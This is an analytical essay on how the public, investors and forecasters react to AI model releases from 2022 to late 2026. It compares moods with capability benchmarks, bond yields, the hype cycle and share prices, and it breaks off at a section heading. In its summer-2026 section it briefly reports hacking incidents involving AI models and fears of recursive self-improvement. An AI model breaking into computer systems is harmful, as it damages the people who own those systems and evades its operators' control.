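People rarely see a random sample of evidence about AI, because companies, journalists and critics choose what to pass on. Suppose a new model is exactly on trend, and its results on ten benchmarks scatter independently around that trend. On average, its best result will be 1.5 standard deviations above the trend and its worst 1.5 below. The company has an incentive to advertise the best result, and a critic has an incentive to write about the worst. Both results are genuine, but they give readers opposite impressions of a model that should not have changed anyone's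 forecast. Results on real benchmarks tend to rise and fall together, which would make the gap between the best and worst results smaller.

People also want weak evidence, even when it isn't worth buying. Augenblick and colleagues let participants pay to see up to three cards before guessing which deck they came from. When the decks were similar (55% against 45%), a card was worth less than it cost, but most participants bought at least one. When the decks were easier to tell apart (73% against 27%), three cards were worth buying, but 81% of participants bought fewer. Curiosity may explain some of the unnecessary purchases. If readers of AI news have similar tastes, publishers will do better with a stream of small stories than with an occasional careful study.

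People also copy estimates from one another. In October 2022, 91 users of the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, two websites that often discuss AI, said whose views they relied on about how soon advanced AI would arrive. They most often named their own judgement and Ajeya Cotra, each at least twice as often as anyone else. The respondents were volunteers, so they may not have been typical even of those websites' users.

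If a widely trusted forecaster changes a date after a striking release, many other people will change theirs, and an observer may mistake the changes for independent judgements. Evidence that favours a claim by 3 to 2 should raise its probability from 50% to 60%. Someone who hears the same evidence from five people and counts it five times will reach 88% instead. Few people would go that far, judging by the card experiment, in which participants gave too little weight to several cards seen together.

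Some forecasters try to limit the problem. *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* advises people who haven't formed their own view to name the person whose view they are repeating. A footnote in *broad timelines* explains that, to avoid "deference cascades", its writer usually states probabilities closer to an independent view than to one that takes account of other people's views. The 2022 survey suggests that copying is common in these circles, but it doesn't show how much copying adds to the swings in opinion.

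### When a large revision is right

The experiments used cards, coins and urns with known rules, and most of the other evidence comes from financial markets and short-term forecasts. Nobody knows the rules that govern AI progress, so it is harder to say how strongly people should react to a new model. Lewis (2023), in *Rational predictions often update predictably*, points out that a sensible forecast can drift in one direction for a long time, so even a predictable change of mind is not enough to show an error. The chance of an event happening by a fixed date, for example, should usually fall a little each day it doesn't happen, perhaps from 10% to 9% to 8%. Repeated swings back and forth are a better sign of overreaction than a steady drift.

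Economists also disagree about how widely diagnostic expectations apply. In *Why Diagnostic Expectations Cannot Replace REH* (the rational expectations hypothesis), Frydman and Frydman (2022) argue that the psychological findings behind the theory don't justify using it as a general model of people's errors. With a fixed θ, the formula also predicts overreaction to all news, however informative, but Augenblick and colleagues found that people underreact to strong signals. The swing in the worked example is therefore most plausible for ordinary releases, which reveal little about the growth rate.

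Sometimes a release does mark a lasting shift in the process behind the trend. OpenAI's o1 did so in December 2024, when it scored about nine points above the older trend on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Given the usual scatter around that trend, the score was at most about 25 times as likely under a faster trend as under the old one. An observer who had put the chance of a shift at 2% could therefore have raised it to at most about a third based on this score alone.

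But observers also knew that o1 was one of the first reasoning models, a type that developers could expect to improve further. Someone who had put the chance of a shift at 20% for this reason would have been right to raise it to 86% after seeing the result. When a single release justifies such a large revision, the card and urn experiments suggest that people are more likely to react too little than too much.

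## Public reactions to model releases, set against the measurements

Nobody has run the card and urn experiments with AI news, but the releases since 2022 offer a rougher test. Epoch AI and METR have measured most of the models that drew wide public attention, so we can compare what people said at the time with how capable the models were and what came next.

The table covers releases where the model, or press reports about it, led well-known researchers, investors or journalists to make sweeping claims about the overall pace of AI progress. For each release, it gives the highest score of any public model on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), at the time and six months later. At the trend since September 2024, the highest score rises seven points in six months.

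| Episode | Mood | Best ECI score then | Six months later | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, November 2022 | Astonishment | 118.6 | 125.8 | 7.2 |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Excitement and alarm | 126.2 | 126.2 | 0.0 |
| Reports of a "wall", November 2024 | Progress is stalling | 136.6 | 147.1 | 10.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | China has caught up cheaply | 142.7 | 147.5 | 4.8 |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | Disappointment | 150.0 | 156.2 | 6.2 |
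| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Excitement among programmers | 153.1 | 161.7 | 8.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Excitement spreads | 156.2 | 162.5 | 6.3 |

The ChatGPT row comes from an older version of the index, so its scores aren't fully comparable with the others. It is too early to add the swings in public reaction from summer and autumn 2026.

Progress was fastest after reporters said AI had hit a wall, and it paused after GPT-4 persuaded many people that AI was about to transform the world. But the excitement of the winter of 2025–26 was followed by six months of growth at roughly the normal rate or faster, so predicting the opposite of the public mood would not have worked either. The table also leaves out models that people received calmly, so it can't show how often public reactions are about right.

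### ChatGPT and GPT-4

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. The GPT-3.5 models behind it, which Epoch AI scores at 118.6, dated from March of that year. The public was therefore reacting more to a free chat window that anyone could use than to a new level of capability.

GPT-4 followed on March 14, 2023, and scored 125.8 on the same version of the index. The 90% intervals for these early models are wide, at 104 to 122 for GPT-3.5 and 115 to 133 for GPT-4, but people who worked with both had little doubt that GPT-4 was better. According to Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt*, GPT-3.5 had been useful mainly as a proof of concept, while companies such as Duolingo and Morgan Stanley built GPT-4 into their products. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most respected researchers in the field, began to warn publicly that advanced AI could threaten human existence.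 In an open letter, the Future of Life Institute asked companies to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months.

GPT-4 then led the index for about a year, by Epoch AI's count, longer than any model since. No public model beat it until February 2024, when Claude 3 Opus scored 0.3 points higher. Anyone who had expected another leap of the same size within the year was too early. But the warnings concerned a longer period, so one slow year is only weak evidence against them, and by June 2026 the record was 36 points above GPT-4's score.

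### The "wall" of November 2024

On November 9, 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, was a smaller improvement over GPT-4 than GPT-4 had been over GPT-3. Reuters and Bloomberg soon published similar reports about other companies. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and long one of the strongest believers in training larger models on more data, told Reuters that the gains from this approach had levelled off. Many commentators concluded that AI had hit a wall. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied on X that "there is no wall".

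The reporting on Orion was fairly accurate. OpenAI released the model in February 2025 as GPT-4.5, and it scored 137.6. Epoch AI's trend for non-reasoning models was at 135.6 that day, so the old method was still producing its usual slow gains. But GPT-4.5 scored five points below o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI had released ten weeks earlier.

The mistake was to judge the whole field by one technique. Between GPT-4 and the summer of 2026, the two largest jumps in the record score were 6.6 points with o1-mini in September 2024, before the reports, and 6.0 points with o1 that December, after them. OpenAI announced o3 on December 20 and released it in April 2025, when it scored 147.1. Few outsiders could have known how much reasoning models would improve, but the first two had been publicly available for eight weeks when the reports appeared.

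### DeepSeek-R1 and Nvidia

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released its reasoning model R1 on January 20, 2025. Anyone could download it, and DeepSeek said that the final training run of the model it was built on had cost less than $6 million. The investor Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment". On January 27, shares in Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI, fell 17%. Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value, then the largest one-day loss for any company.

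One belief behind the panic was that China had caught up. R1 scored 139.7, three points below o1, which was five weeks older. Epoch's trend line for the leading reasoning models passed 139.7 in mid-November 2024, so R1 was about two months behind the frontier. That was closer than many Americans had thought possible, so their surprise was justified in this respect.

DeepSeek later fell further behind. Its V4-Pro scored 149.2 in April 2026, a level the trend line had reached nine months earlier. That July, Kimi K3 from Moonshot, another Chinese company, was about five months behind.

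Investors also feared that cheap training would reduce demand for chips. That can't be checked against a capability score, which leaves out cost. Cheaper AI could require fewer chips per model but more in total if people used it much more. Nvidia's shares set a new record in June 2025, so investors, at least, had changed their minds within five months.

### GPT-5 was a large step and a small one

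OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, 29 months after GPT-4. Altman had raised expectations by comparing GPT-4 to a college student and GPT-5 to a PhD-level expert in any subject.

Many reviewers saw GPT-5 as a more modest advance. *Slaughterhouse GPT-5* (2025), an article from the news site Puck, described a "downshift" from giant leaps to incremental gains across the industry. Five days after the release, the writer Cal Newport asked in The New Yorker what would happen if AI didn't get much better than this. In *GPT-5*, Wildeford reported that the model was level with its rivals from Google and xAI on doctoral-level science questions, did no better than xAI's Grok 4 on the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI, and led on a test of research skills by less than the margin of error. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, it improved in line with the trend.

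The step looks larger or smaller depending on the model chosen for comparison. The time horizons here come from METR's original tasks and from the larger set it introduced in January 2026.

| GPT-5 compared with | Time between releases | ECI gain | Time horizon, original tasks | Time horizon, 2026 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 29 months | 23.8 points | about 25 times as long | about 61 times as long |
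| o3 | under 4 months | 2.9 points | 1.5 times as long | 1.8 times as long |

Epoch AI compared the gain from GPT-3 to GPT-4 with the gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5. The time horizon grew by a factor of 36 over 33 months in the first step and by a factor of 25 over 29 months in the second, and both fit the long-term trend. The second step was smaller mainly because it took less time. The time horizon doubled every 6.4 months in the first step and every 6.2 months in the second.

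The gain over o3 was also on trend. GPT-5 came 113 days after o3, and its horizon on METR's original tasks was 1.5 times as long, as expected from METR's estimate that the horizon on those tasks doubles every 196 days. The gain on the newer tasks was 1.8-fold, which matches the doubling time of 131 days since 2023. GPT-5 was also within a tenth of a point of the trend line on the ECI, though Epoch fitted that line later, using data that included GPT-5.

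By April 2025, o3 had already achieved 88% of the improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-5. The record rose ten times from GPT-4 to GPT-5, by an average of 2.4 points. GPT-5 itself beat the previous record, set by o3-pro in June, by 2.5 points, which was close to the average. If OpenAI had called o3 "GPT-5", reviewers would have seen a gain of 21 points over GPT-4.

The steps between leading models have shrunk because releases have become more frequent. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead on the index has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and the median leader has lasted about seven weeks. At 14 points a year, seven weeks of progress comes to 1.9 points. Epoch's 90% interval for o3's score runs from 145.3 to 148.5, so a typical new leader improves on the old one by less than the uncertainty in a single score. If companies released one leading model a year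 at the same pace of progress, each would be 14 points better than the last, about twice the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

Many users also judged GPT-5 on other grounds. It combined a fast model with a slower reasoning model and chose between them automatically, and Altman said a fault in this switch made GPT-5 seem much less capable on the first day. The score of 150 is for the reasoning model at a high setting. Other users missed GPT-4o's friendlier manner, and their complaints led OpenAI to restore that model for paying customers within days. But GPT-5 could be a big improvement for people who had never tried a reasoning model, and Wildeford's subtitle calls it "a giant leap for normal people".

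Obsolete called the story of a slowdown "a potent example of expectations shaping reality". The critics had a point about the size of the step, and nothing in the measurements supports Altman's comparison with an expert in every subject. For three months after the release they also seemed right about the trend, since the record rose only 0.3 points. Then Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.1 on November 18, and by early February the record was 156.2.

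### Schrittwieser's predictions

Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at Anthropic, published "Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again" on a personal website on September 27, 2025, some weeks before AI shares and sentiment fell that autumn. The essay compares talk of an AI plateau with the first weeks of COVID-19, when politicians and journalists treated a pandemic as a remote possibility long after the growth in cases had made it predictable. Schrittwieser argues that people now see AI make mistakes and conclude that it will never do the job, or notice little difference between two consecutive models and conclude that progress is over.

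The comparison with an epidemic describes the error well, since both groups judged a growing quantity by its present size. It is weaker as a reason to expect AI progress to continue, because nobody understands the causes of that progress as well as epidemiologists understand the causes of an epidemic. Schrittwieser reduced this problem by extrapolating only a little over two years ahead and giving dates for the predictions.

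The first prediction was that by mid-2026 models could work on their own for a full eight-hour day. Extrapolating the trend would have given almost exactly the same date. GPT-5's horizon was 138 minutes, and at one doubling every 196 days, model horizons would have reached eight hours in late July 2026. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 passed eight hours in February. METR later corrected an error in its method and revised the estimate to 11 hours and 59 minutes.

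That estimate is less certain than it looks. METR (2026) found that other reasonable curves lower recent models' horizons by up to 35%, enough to put Opus 4.6 just below eight hours. Errors in the estimated task lengths may have inflated the figure by a similar amount. But several months remained before the prediction's deadline, and in May METR added an even stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview. The prediction came true on the 50% horizon, the measure the essay used.

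It is harder to defend if taken literally. METR stresses that a time horizon is not the length of time an AI can work unaided. A manager would also want more than a 50% chance of success, and at 80% reliability Opus 4.6's horizon was just over an hour.

Schrittwieser also predicted that at least one model would match human experts across many industries before the end of 2026. The essay relied on GDPval, an OpenAI test in which professionals from 44 occupations blindly compare AI's work with that of experts. In December 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 had matched or beaten the experts in 71% of comparisons. By that standard, the prediction came true a year early. But GDPval tasks come with clear instructions and the necessary files. When Hong tested six models on Epoch's own work, all of them fell short. The prediction was therefore right about well-specified tasks but has not yet come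 true for whole jobs.

The last prediction is that models will frequently outperform experts on many tasks by the end of 2027. That date has not arrived, and the prediction will be hard to prove wrong because "frequently" and "many" are vague.

### Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6

Claude Opus 4.5, released on November 24, 2025, scored an unremarkable 150.0 on the general index. That was three points below Gemini 3 Pro, released six days earlier, and more than four points below the trend. Programmers were nevertheless excited. In December, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer.

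Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex both came out on February 5, 2026. A few days later the entrepreneur Matt Shumer published "Something Big Is Happening", which, like Schrittwieser's essay, compared the moment to the eve of the pandemic. Shumer's essay spread far beyond the industry. Yet the two models scored 155.0 and 156.2, both below the 157.1 that the trend predicted.

METR's tasks, which resemble programmers' work more closely, gave the excitement more support. In ten weeks, the time horizon rose from under five hours for Opus 4.5 to about twelve for Opus 4.6. Much of this rise came from a handful of machine-learning research tasks that METR had made public. The success rate went from 0% to 100% on one of them and from 25% to 100% on another. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks.

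On the private tasks alone, Opus 4.6's horizon was 7 hours and 11 minutes. For most models, the choice of tasks changes the horizon by only 5% to 10%. If that holds for Opus 4.5, the horizon grew by a factor of about 1.5 between the two models, the same growth that a doubling time of 131 days would produce in ten weeks. The programmers could still be right that something important had changed for them, because steady progress can improve a tool until using it starts to save time.

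### The summer of 2026 and its critics

Alarming and impressive news followed for months. In April Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos could find software flaws better than most security experts. Later there was a hacking incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, and Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar incidents with their own models. Anthropic and OpenAI each announced a mathematical breakthrough. In September the Anthropic engineer Jacob Coxon resigned, warning that both companies were racing towards self-improving superintelligence.

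The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the linguist Emily Bender (2026) thought journalists had repeated the companies' claims far too readily. In *「超知能」近づく？* ("Superintelligence" approaching?), the Japanese edition of an essay for MIT Technology Review, they argue that the claims proved weaker when experts in the relevant fields examined them. In their account, the hacking incidents resulted from poor security, and the mathematics was less original than it had seemed. They object to the phrase "rogue model" because it makes the product sound powerful and shifts the blame from the company to the software. They want policymakers to ignore the sense of urgency that companies create and to rely on independent experts.

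Some of the measurements support the view that progress had slowed. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 set a record of 162.5 on June 9, and no model on Epoch's list beat it in the next nine weeks. By mid-August the record was two points below the trend line. The amount of news did not reflect the pace of progress on the public frontier. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) for July also introduced a test, based on a complex board game, in which AI struggled to learn from experience.

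The same newsletter reported that disclosures of software flaws spiked after the release of Mythos, and Epoch took this as a sign that AI was finding flaws in large numbers. This is some evidence from outside Anthropic that the claim about Mythos was more than marketing. The nine quiet weeks on the index in 2026 were no more significant than the three quiet months after GPT-5.

Gebru and Bender's arguments about incentives and responsibility would hold even if AI capability kept doubling on schedule. If a model breaks into a badly protected system, the weak defences make the feat less impressive, but the company that ran the model is still responsible. Their essay is a weaker case for expecting little from the next models, and it appeared just before a remarkable autumn for AI.

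### October and November 2026

On October 26, about a month after the essay, OpenAI released computer-checked proofs of several results that mathematicians had tried for decades to prove, and in November AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. The complaint about novelty, whatever its merits in the summer, does not fit these results. The same month, according to Newsroom America, METR's finding that AI might have doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic raised fears of full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever better successors.

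Public reaction shifted more than the usual measurements did. METR's time horizon kept doubling at about its recent rate. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist known for scepticism about AI hype, welcomed METR's more creative tests and was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended work. An unsolved conjecture is an all-or-nothing test, so a steady rise in ability looks like decades of failure followed by a proof.

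The ECI gives more reason to suspect a change of pace. Claude Fable 5.2's record of 174 in November was six points above the trend line, which would not have reached that score for another five months. No earlier record since September 2024 had been more than two points above the line. This is only one score, but if the next few records are also far above the line, the people who felt a change in autumn 2026 will have been right.

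### Headlines and bond yields

Anyone who knows what happened next can find a quotation to match it. A writer could quote Puck to show that people underrated GPT-5, or Obsolete to show that they recognised that the pessimism was mistaken. Wildeford's title, which mentions both a small step and a giant leap, could support either claim. The moods in the table at the start are judgements of the same kind, and another writer might have chosen different words. A fairer study would choose the publications and dates in advance and count every article.

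Market prices avoid some of this because they reflect all trades rather than a selection. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) studied yields on US government bonds, the annual return a buyer locks in. These bonds have no direct link to AI companies' profits, so a reaction suggests that investors have changed their minds about the whole economy. The paper's July 2026 revision covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model.

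Long-term yields fell around these dates, on average by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. For a bond that makes a single payment in 20 years, a fall of that size raises the price by about 2%. To check whether this was chance, Andrews and Farboodi compared the real release dates with randomly chosen dates in the same years. They also left out up to three releases at a time, and the pattern remained. They had found a similar fall in the first version of their paper, which covered only releases from 2023 and 2024.

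They then sorted the releases using Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast future events. A release counted as good news if the median forecast for the arrival of general AI moved earlier around that date, and as bad news if it moved later. Yields fell mostly around good news and changed little around bad news, perhaps because even the bad-news releases raised expectations on other questions, such as whether human-level AI would arrive before 2040.

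Yields should have bounced back within days if investors had just been carried away by a launch, so this looks different from the brief excitement of headlines. The fall also seems to have begun before the releases, which is plausible because outside experts sometimes had early access to the models. But six weeks is too short to show that investors were right.

The direction of the change is also a puzzle. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save, and so do people who fear that they won't survive, so both hopes and fears about AI ought to raise yields. In Andrews and Farboodi's simplest model, and leaving out changes in uncertainty,

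change in yield = γ × change in expected growth + change in the yearly chance of an extreme outcome

where γ measures people's aversion to risk and an extreme outcome is either human extinction or an end to scarcity. With γ = 2, the average release corresponds to a fall of 0.049 percentage points in expected yearly growth of consumption, or of 0.098 points in the yearly chance of an extreme outcome. Taken at face value, investors saw each new model as a reason to expect a slightly poorer or more ordinary future.

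Other explanations allow for optimism. AI may enrich wealthy households that save much of their gains and put some into bonds, or it may improve the government's finances and make its debt safer. A follow-up by another researcher, *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), found that yields fell around releases of models whose weights companies kept private, but rose around releases of models that anyone could download, such as DeepSeek-R1.

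## The hype cycle, and how a bubble can form around a technology that works

Shares in AI companies fell sharply in October and November 2026, while measured AI capability reached record highs. Many commentators explain such reversals with the hype cycle, a model that the research firm Gartner has published since 1995. The model describes a familiar experience, but most technologies don't follow it, and it leaves out the arithmetic that shows how investors can lose fortunes on a technology that works.

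### Gartner's five stages

In Gartner's model, the cycle starts with an "innovation trigger", a breakthrough or striking demonstration that draws press coverage. Early successes then raise hopes to a "peak of inflated expectations". When products disappoint their first buyers, interest and funding fall into a "trough of disillusionment". The surviving suppliers fix the faults while users learn what the technology is good for, a stage Gartner calls the "slope of enlightenment". Finally, ordinary companies adopt the technology, and expectations settle on a "plateau of productivity". Every year Gartner's analysts place dozens of technologies on this curve and estimate how long each will take to reach the plateau.

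The hype cycle curve combines a bell-shaped burst of excitement with an S-curve of technical and commercial maturity. The combined curve has a deep trough if the excitement is large and fades long before the technology matures, but it may have no trough if the technology matures quickly.

The vertical axis of the hype cycle shows expectations, as judged by Gartner's analysts. They put generative AI at the peak in 2023 and in the trough in 2025. But the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rose from 150 in August 2025 to 174 now, so the technology improved at least as fast as before while Gartner had it in the trough.

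The consultant Stringham (2026) argues in *Investor skepticism won't end the AI era. It will fix it* that AI as a whole shouldn't be placed at a single point on the hype cycle, because each tool is at a different stage. That is reasonable, but it makes the model almost impossible to refute, since somebody can always find an AI product to fit each stage.

### How many technologies follow the curve

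In *The hype cycle model* (2016), Dedehayir and Steinert looked for hype cycles in Gartner's own records. They found inconsistencies between those records and the model, and suggested that researchers study peaks, disappointments and recoveries without assuming every technology goes through all three.

The venture capitalist Michael Mullany reviewed Gartner's yearly charts of emerging technologies for *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016). More than 200 technologies had appeared on them, over 50 for only one year. By his count, only a handful, including cloud computing and 3D printing, had been on the charts from early on and then moved through the stages roughly as predicted.

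In a later count, *Artificial intelligence is losing hype* (2024), The Economist estimated that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies go from excitement through disappointment to wide use. Many others spread without a slump. Of those that do fall into the trough, about six in ten never recover. Stringham writes that every major technology wave looks undervalued in its trough, but people call a wave "major" only after it has recovered.

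Funding data suggest the pattern fits some parts of AI better than others. The Chinese publication Dongcha Beating built a database of 914 AI companies and described it in *我们研究了914家AI公司，重新理解了泡沫* ("We studied 914 AI companies and came to a new understanding of bubbles") (Huxiu, 2026). Funding for self-driving cars fell from $11.1 billion in 2021 to $1.7 billion in 2023, then reached $18.7 billion in the first eleven months of 2026. Funding for computer vision fell 67% in the two years after its 2020 peak. Yet total private investment in AI has not halved in any year since 2013, because investors mostly moved their money from one kind of AI to another.

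These figures need checking because Dongcha Beating chose the companies itself, and its article counts 239 public promises about AI but lists outcomes for only 124. If the funding figures are roughly right, slumps in one kind of AI product are common and are weak evidence of a slump in AI as a whole.

### Amara's law

People often cite the hype cycle together with a remark attributed to Roy Amara, a president of the Institute for the Future, a California research group. The remark, known as Amara's law, is that people overestimate a technology's effect in the short run and underestimate it in the long run.

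A forecast that follows a steep straight line can overestimate a technology's effect at first and underestimate it later. Suppose the effect starts at 1 and doubles every year, but excited observers expect it to grow by 20 every year. After three years, they expect 61 and get 8. The effect overtakes their forecast during the eighth year, and after ten years they expect 201 and get 1,024. Exponential growth bias explains only the underestimate, so the early overestimate needs another cause, such as overreaction to an impressive demonstration.

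The law is hard to test because it gives no dates. A good test would compare forecasts that the same people made at the same time about the same technology, some for a few years ahead and some for decades ahead. To support the law, most of the short-term forecasts would have to be too high and most of the long-term ones too low. The sample would also have to include technologies that failed, such as supersonic passenger flight. Many people in the 1960s expected it to become normal, and they overestimated its long-run effect too.

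### Why a share price can halve while the technology improves

A share's price depends on cash that its owner will receive over many years. Let D be next year's cash flow, g its yearly growth and r the yearly return that investors demand. If growth continues for ever and r is larger than g, then

price = D/(1 + r) + D(1 + g)/(1 + r)² + … = D/(r − g)

| Return demanded (r) | Expected growth (g) | Price as a multiple of next year's cash flow |
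|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | 50 |
| 10% | 6% | 25 |
| 11% | 8% | 33 |

When investors cut the growth they expect from 8% to 6%, the price halves. The company has the same products, customers and engineers as the day before, and investors still expect it to grow. If they instead demand a return one percentage point higher, the price falls by a third, for reasons that may have nothing to do with the company.

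No company grows at 8% forever, so the length of the boom also matters. Suppose cash flow grows by 30% a year for ten years and by 3% a year after that. At a 10% return, the company is worth 106 times this year's cash flow. If the fast growth lasts only five years, it is worth 42 times, or 60% less. The company's results are identical in both cases for the first five years, so investors face the same difficulty as people who try to estimate the ceiling of a logistic curve from its early part.

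A bubble is a period in which asset prices exceed what later earnings can justify. For one to form, investors must overestimate growth, how long it will last, or how much of the benefit companies can keep, but they can be right about how good the technology is.

### Internet traffic before and after the crash

The dot-com bubble formed around the internet, one of the most successful technologies in history. In the late 1990s, executives at the telecoms company WorldCom claimed that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, and the US Department of Commerce repeated the figure in a 1998 report. The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko checked it against data from network operators. The table compares the traffic estimates in his *Internet traffic growth* (2003) with the Nasdaq Composite, a share index that includes many technology companies.

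| December | Traffic on US internet backbones (terabytes a month) | Nasdaq at the end of the year |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 1,500 | 1,291 |
| 1997 | 2,500–4,000 | 1,570 |
| 1998 | 5,000–8,000 | 2,193 |
| 1999 | 10,000–16,000 | 4,069 |
| 2000 | 20,000–35,000 | 2,471 |
| 2001 | 40,000–70,000 | 1,950 |
| 2002 | 80,000–140,000 | 1,336 |

Internet traffic roughly doubled every year, both before and during the crash. From the end of 1999 to the end of 2002, it grew eight- or ninefold, while the Nasdaq lost two-thirds of its value. If traffic had doubled every 100 days, it would have grown almost 2,000-fold.

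Internet traffic once doubled every 112 days, growing from about 16 terabytes a month in December 1994 to 1,500 two years later. Telecoms companies assumed this rate would last for years and borrowed heavily to lay cable for traffic that didn't come in time. Traffic kept growing exponentially, but much more slowly than they had assumed. WorldCom went bankrupt in 2002. Shares in Cisco, which made much of the equipment that carried the traffic, didn't pass their March 2000 record until December 2025.

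An investor can be right that there is a bubble and still know little about when to sell. Stringham compares asking whether AI is overvalued today to asking the same about the internet in 1996. An investor who thought shares were too expensive at the end of that year would have watched the Nasdaq more than triple in three years, then fall almost back to where it started.

### The fall in AI shares in autumn 2026

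AI shares reached a record high on October 6, 2026. By then they had risen more than 500% since ChatGPT's release, according to figures from the analyst Jim Bianco in 24/7 Wall St.'s *AI stocks just logged their 7th-worst two-year selloff* (2026). The table lists the main events of the decline that followed alongside capability results from the same weeks.

| Date | Shares | AI capability |
|---|---|---|
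| October 6 | AI shares reach their record | |
| October 26 | | OpenAI releases computer-checked proofs of long-standing problems |
| First week of November | The Nasdaq falls 5.5% in a day | |
| November 9 | | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2, which sets an ECI record |
| November 12 | Nvidia's chief executive resigns, and its shares close 4.3% lower | |
| November 19 | The S&P 500 falls 2%, while Anthropic gains 17% on its first day of trading | |
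| November 20 | Anthropic's shares fall | METR's new tests show time horizons still doubling about every 3.6 months |
| November 23 | Nvidia reinstates its chief executive, and US shares have their best day since April 2025 | |
| November 25 | Shares fall sharply again | |

Associated Press' *Wall Street shakes again* (2026) reports that investors first feared that AI shares had become too expensive, then that high interest rates would reduce borrowing for growth. After Democrats did well in the midterm elections, investors also worried about tougher regulation and limits on data centres. None of these worries was that AI had stopped improving, though journalists' explanations of daily price moves are partly guesswork.

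The Nasdaq's one-day fall of 5.5% was its largest in 19 months, according to Radar Digital's *Nasdaq falls 5.52% and enters correction amid AI stock selloff* (2026). The fall came before the upheaval at Nvidia, so the upheaval can't have started the slide.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive and a prominent promoter of AI, resigned on November 12. Nvidia's shares fell by as much as 14% that morning, but Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close lower as Nvidia CEO exit rattles AI trade* (2026) reports that two rival chipmakers, AMD and Broadcom, each gained more than 5%. Fund manager Jed Ellerbroek told Xinhua that customers would buy from others if Nvidia's chips were no longer the best. Five days later, Nvidia reported quarterly earnings above analysts' expectations.

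Nvidia's board rejected Huang's offer to return, then reversed itself within days. President Trump had pressed for the reversal, according to Huamani and Madhani (2026) in *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*. The US stock market rallied on the day of the reversal but was still $5 trillion below its peak, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *'Doesn't answer the big questions'*. Nvidia lost much of its gain two days later, ABC News (2026) reports in *Stocks tumble as tech sell-off resumes; Nvidia falls 7%*.

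Rising interest rates probably did more lasting damage. On the day Huang resigned, the yield on ten-year US government bonds rose from 4.98% to 5.1%. If investors in the 8%-growth company raised the return they demand by the same 0.12 points, its price would fall by almost 6%. Traders also expected the US Federal Reserve to raise rates in December. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks plunge as Anthropic debut fails to lift AI trade* (2026) reports that the Fed's vice chair, Philip Jefferson, said building AI infrastructure was adding to inflation. The AI boom could therefore lower the price of AI shares by driving up interest rates, even if every data centre made money.

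### Anthropic's share offering

Anthropic sold shares to the public this fall. Reuters' *Wall St slides as Anthropic's debut fails to revive AI trade optimism* (2026) reports that the company had planned to charge $70 to $78 a share, but demand was high enough to charge $83, and it raised $81 billion. No company had raised more in a first offering. On November 19, the shares opened at $111.50 and closed at about $97.

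The Associated Press's *US stocks waver as tech sell-off continues and Anthropic falls* (2026) reported losses the next day, and on November 25 the shares traded at about $79. Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026) reported that by December 4 they were about 45% above the offer price, or roughly $120, a rise of about half in nine days.

Investors may have learned something about Anthropic's prospects in those nine days, but hardly enough to change the value of its future earnings by half, unless that value depends on assumptions nobody can firmly establish. A price that can move that much on so little new information is a very poor gauge of AI progress. Investors weren't simply abandoning AI, either. During one of the worst weeks of the year for technology shares, they paid more in the offering than Anthropic had first asked.

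### What fund managers told Bank of America

For its monthly survey in November 2026, Bank of America questioned 169 professional investors, who managed $461 billion. The share who said companies were overinvesting exceeded the share who said they were underinvesting by 38 percentage points, a record.

In *Investors slashed tech exposure allocations by most since 2006*, John (2026) reports that 52% of investors expected a hyperscaler (one of the companies that run the largest data centres) to announce a cut in capital spending within six months. The net percentage holding more technology stocks than their benchmark fell from 37% to 12%, the largest monthly drop since June 2006. According to Kommersant's *Bank of America* (2026), the share who named an AI bubble as the biggest risk rose from 23% to 34%.

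The survey ran from November 6 to 12, according to the Chinese financial site East Money, so most of the managers must have answered before Huang resigned. Their doubts were mainly about spending and returns.

The fund managers weren't panicking, however. *Fund Managers Cut Their Tech Overweight by the Most Since 2006* (2026), an article on the hedge-fund site HedgeCo, reports that they held only 3.6% of their assets in cash, less than in October, and that only 3% of them expected a recession. On balance they still held more technology shares than usual, so many of those who feared a bubble stood to lose if it burst.

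Surveys like this have a mixed record as warnings. In Bank of America's November 2025 survey, 45% of respondents named an AI bubble as the biggest risk, a higher percentage than a year later. AI shares then climbed to their record high of October 2026.

### Marcus's financial argument

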